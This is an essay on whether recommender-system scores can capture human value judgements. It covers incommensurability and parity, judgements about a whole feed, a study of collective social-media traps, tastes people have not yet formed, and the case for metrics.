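Suppose a system has to put either a video of a dog stealing a sandwich or a long report on neglect in local care homes at the top of someone's feed. Its formula scores the video 0.31 and the report 0.30, so the video goes first.

Sociologists call this commensuration, which *What's New with Numbers?* (Mennicken and Espeland, 2019) defines as comparing different entities by a common metric. The law school ranking is a well-studied case. In *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021), Wendy Espeland recalls that the ranking's publisher applied one formula to schools with different missions, including some devoted to public service. Michael Sauder adds that deans knew their schools' particular strengths and were frustrated that outsiders looked only at a single number.

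The deans' complaint could mean only that the formula was crude. A deeper objection is that some things have no correct place on a common scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, two things are incommensurable when neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good. The best-known argument that such cases exist uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. But if they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, and that doesn't seem right.

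The same reasoning applies to the feed. Suppose the user thinks it over and finds neither the video nor the report on care homes better. Adding another good joke would improve the video but wouldn't make it better than the report, so the original video and the report can't have been equal.

No single score can represent this judgement, however much data the system has. If the video and the report have different scores, the formula ranks one above the other, but the user thinks neither is better. If they have the same score, the improved video must score above the report, but the user doesn't think it is better than the report.

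Two numbers per item are enough to carry this judgement, however. The video might score 8 for humour and 1 for importance, the improved video 8.5 and 1, and the report 2 and 9. If one item counts as better only when it is at least as good in both respects and better in one, the improved video beats the original, and neither video beats the report. The judgement is lost only when the formula adds the two numbers together.

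Philosophers disagree about whether such judgements are correct. Some think one option is better and people don't know enough to tell which, so a correct score could exist. Others think "better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. Ruth Chang argues for a further relation, "on a par", which holds between two comparable things when neither is better and they are not equal.

She argues for comparability in small steps. A brilliant comic video is clearly better than a careless, barely readable report. If someone improves the report a little at a time, no single improvement could make comparison impossible, so even the finished report must be comparable with the video. But if the two are then on a par, a single number still can't represent how they compare.

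A platform still has to put something first. Hsieh (2007), in *Is incomparability a problem for anyone?*, argues that a choice between incomparable options can be justified. Someone who becomes a clarinettist needn't believe that law would have been a worse career, and a platform can likewise put a funny video ahead of a report without claiming that the video is better. The harm comes from applying a tiny difference every time. If funny videos keep scoring 0.31 and reports 0.30, the reports come second every evening for everyone with those scores.

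A platform could reserve places in the feed for each kind of item, but it would still have to decide how many. Giving reports one place in five, for example, sets their value relative to everything else in the feed. A better starting point is to ask what the comparison is for. The video is better for cheering someone up, and the report is better for choosing a home for an elderly parent. If a user says which of these matters tonight, the two items can be compared for that purpose.

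### Judgements about the whole

People also judge qualities that no single item has. Suppose a feed has room for two posts about a proposed bypass. Posts A1 and A2 argue for it, and B1 and B2 argue against it. The user wants to hear both sides, so any feed with one post from each side is worth 5 to them and any one-sided feed is worth 2.

Suppose a user values a feed of posts A1 and A2 at 2, and a feed of B1 and B2 also at 2, but values A1 with B1 at 5 and A2 with B2 at 5. If a feed's value were the sum of its posts' scores, the four scores would have to total 4 according to the first two feeds and 10 according to the other two. No set of scores can do both, so a system that scores posts one at a time and adds up the results can't represent this user's judgement.

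A system that scores whole feeds can represent a judgement about the feed as a whole, but no computer could score every possible feed. There are more than 10²⁵ ways to choose ten posts from a pool of 1,700, so companies rely on shortcuts, such as X's penalty for repeated posts by the same author.

Some judgements are about more than the user's own feed. Lazar and colleagues point out that a person may want a public sphere that supports democratic debate, yet never see a button that would express this. Clicking on a calm article about the bypass is evidence of interest in the article, but hardly evidence that the reader wants the whole town to argue more calmly.

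In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2024), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues measured how far a personal choice can differ from a judgement of this kind. In 2023 they asked more than 1,000 American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. In one version of the question, everyone else would keep using the app. In another, the other participants at their university were also being offered money to deactivate. In the last, all the participating students would deactivate together.

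The researchers might later make a randomly chosen offer and act on the student's answer, so a student who exaggerated risked an outcome they didn't want.

| What happens for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only this user leaves | Needs to receive $55 | Needs to receive $47 |
| This user leaves, and others have been asked to | Needs to receive $39 | Needs to receive $37 |
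| All participants leave, including this user | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In the last situation, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay. They kept using a product they would have preferred nobody around them to have.

The researchers' model shows how students can keep using a platform they want gone. If a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to a student, using TikTok while others use it is worth −$24 on average. Leaving alone would make the student $55 worse off, so being the only one without it is worth −$79. The student therefore has good reason to open the app, and may leave the same log as a student who loves it. Users who wanted the platform gone most often gave the fear of missing out as their reason for staying.

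The sample was far from typical. Only 57% of the students who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram one, chose to take part in the deactivation study. The mass deactivation would happen only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, and Instagram participants put the chance of that at about 45%. Those who thought it more likely valued the platform even less. When the researchers asked the same questions about map apps, the average value stayed positive in every version, so the method doesn't make people want to abolish whatever they are asked about.

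The exact shares are less certain. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) also reports answers to a direct question about whether students would prefer a world without the platform. Among TikTok users, 33% said yes, while 60% would pay for a month without it on campus. Among Instagram users, more said yes (57%) than would pay (46%). A month on one campus isn't the same as a world without the app, but gaps this large suggest that the shares depend heavily on the question.

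Even so, the study weakens the claim that no signal can carry a collective judgement, because the answers to a well-chosen question carried one. Acting on those answers is harder, because reordering one student's feed can't give that student a campus without TikTok.

Signals from many people can serve more modest collective aims. Lazar and colleagues mention X's Community Notes, which users write to add context to posts. X ranks the notes partly by whether people with different political views approve of them. This agreement can be found only by comparing ratings from different people. It is only a proxy for a healthy debate, since both sides can approve of a note because it is bland.

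### Tastes that people haven't formed yet

The arguments so far depend on the person already having a judgement. Nguyen, following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, describes values that people work out by trying them for a while and noticing how their lives go.

For his first two decades, Nguyen thought of exercise as burning calories on a treadmill. He later took up rock climbing and adopted the usual goal of doing harder climbs, which made him miserable. He began to look for elegant climbs instead, tried to do them with as much control as possible, and came home happy. A survey of the young Nguyen could not have recorded how much he would come to value elegant movement, because he had no opinion about it yet. While he was pursuing difficulty, an app that relied on his behaviour would have recommended harder climbs.

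A record made before a person comes to value something can't contain that value. This limit is less damaging than it sounds, because a recommender system can still make predictions. If people with similar histories came to love free jazz after a few hours of listening, the system can play this person some and see how they respond, much as a friend might when introducing them to jazz.

Predicting people's future tastes is less help in deciding what to show them when those tastes depend on what the system shows. A teenager might come to love jazz if her feed introduced her to it, or chess if it introduced her to that, and be glad afterwards either way. Correct predictions of both outcomes would not determine which to show her, because she has no settled preference between them. A company that chose the option with the highest predicted satisfaction might favour whichever taste is easiest to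 satisfy.

Parents and teachers face the same choice and can't avoid influencing the result. Nguyen suspects that the friend who taught him to enjoy jazz would have been disappointed if, ten years later, he had valued exactly what she did. A company that judges its system by how well it predicts people has no such reason to hope that they will depart from its predictions. It can at least ask them again after a year and give their old answers less weight.

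### The case for compression

Critics of signals still need some way to choose. Reading X's pool of about 1,700 posts would take about fourteen hours at thirty seconds per post. Any method of choosing ten of them has to ignore most of what a careful reader would notice.

Chronological order reduces each post to a single number, its publication time. Lazar and colleagues point out that chronological feeds become unmanageable as people follow more accounts. New posts also push out slightly older ones that matter more, which makes conversation across time zones difficult.

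A newspaper editor who puts a report on care homes on the front page and a story about a sandwich thief on page seven also ranks unlike things in a single order, and does so for every reader at once. Editors can give reasons that readers can argue with, which is an advantage over a recommender's weighted sum. But editors know far less than a platform about what each reader wants, and what they do know comes from sales figures, letters and conversations, which are also signals.

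Speech is also behaviour. When someone says they want less stressful news, a listener has to work out what they mean. Close friends have only each other's words and actions to go on, yet they understand each other's judgements, if imperfectly. The most sweeping sceptical claim, that no outward sign can carry a judgement, must therefore be false. Shared history and the chance to ask "What do you mean?" help friends understand each other. A recommender system can have some of both, as the interviews that build Bluesky feeds suggest.

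A measure can also be useful without being complete. If thousands of people report an advertisement as a scam, a platform can protect everyone else without knowing how the people who reported it felt. Mennicken and Espeland list questions that calculation helps to answer, such as how many of something there are and what to expect, and they warn against treating all quantification as one phenomenon. Nguyen grants that metrics are very good at capturing what everyone would count in the same way. His objection concerns things that take discretion or sensitivity to judge.

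In the Science Friday interview, Nguyen describes engineers at a conference who were building early AI systems to make art. They measured good art by the number of hours people spent watching Netflix. Nguyen objected that they were optimising for addiction. They answered that they would gladly use a better large database if he could show them one, but he didn't think one would ever exist.

The engineers were right that a system needs some target and that he had none to offer. But viewing time doesn't measure artistic quality just because there is no better measure. They could have kept the same data, called the target "hours watched", and let people who looked at the pictures judge whether any were good.
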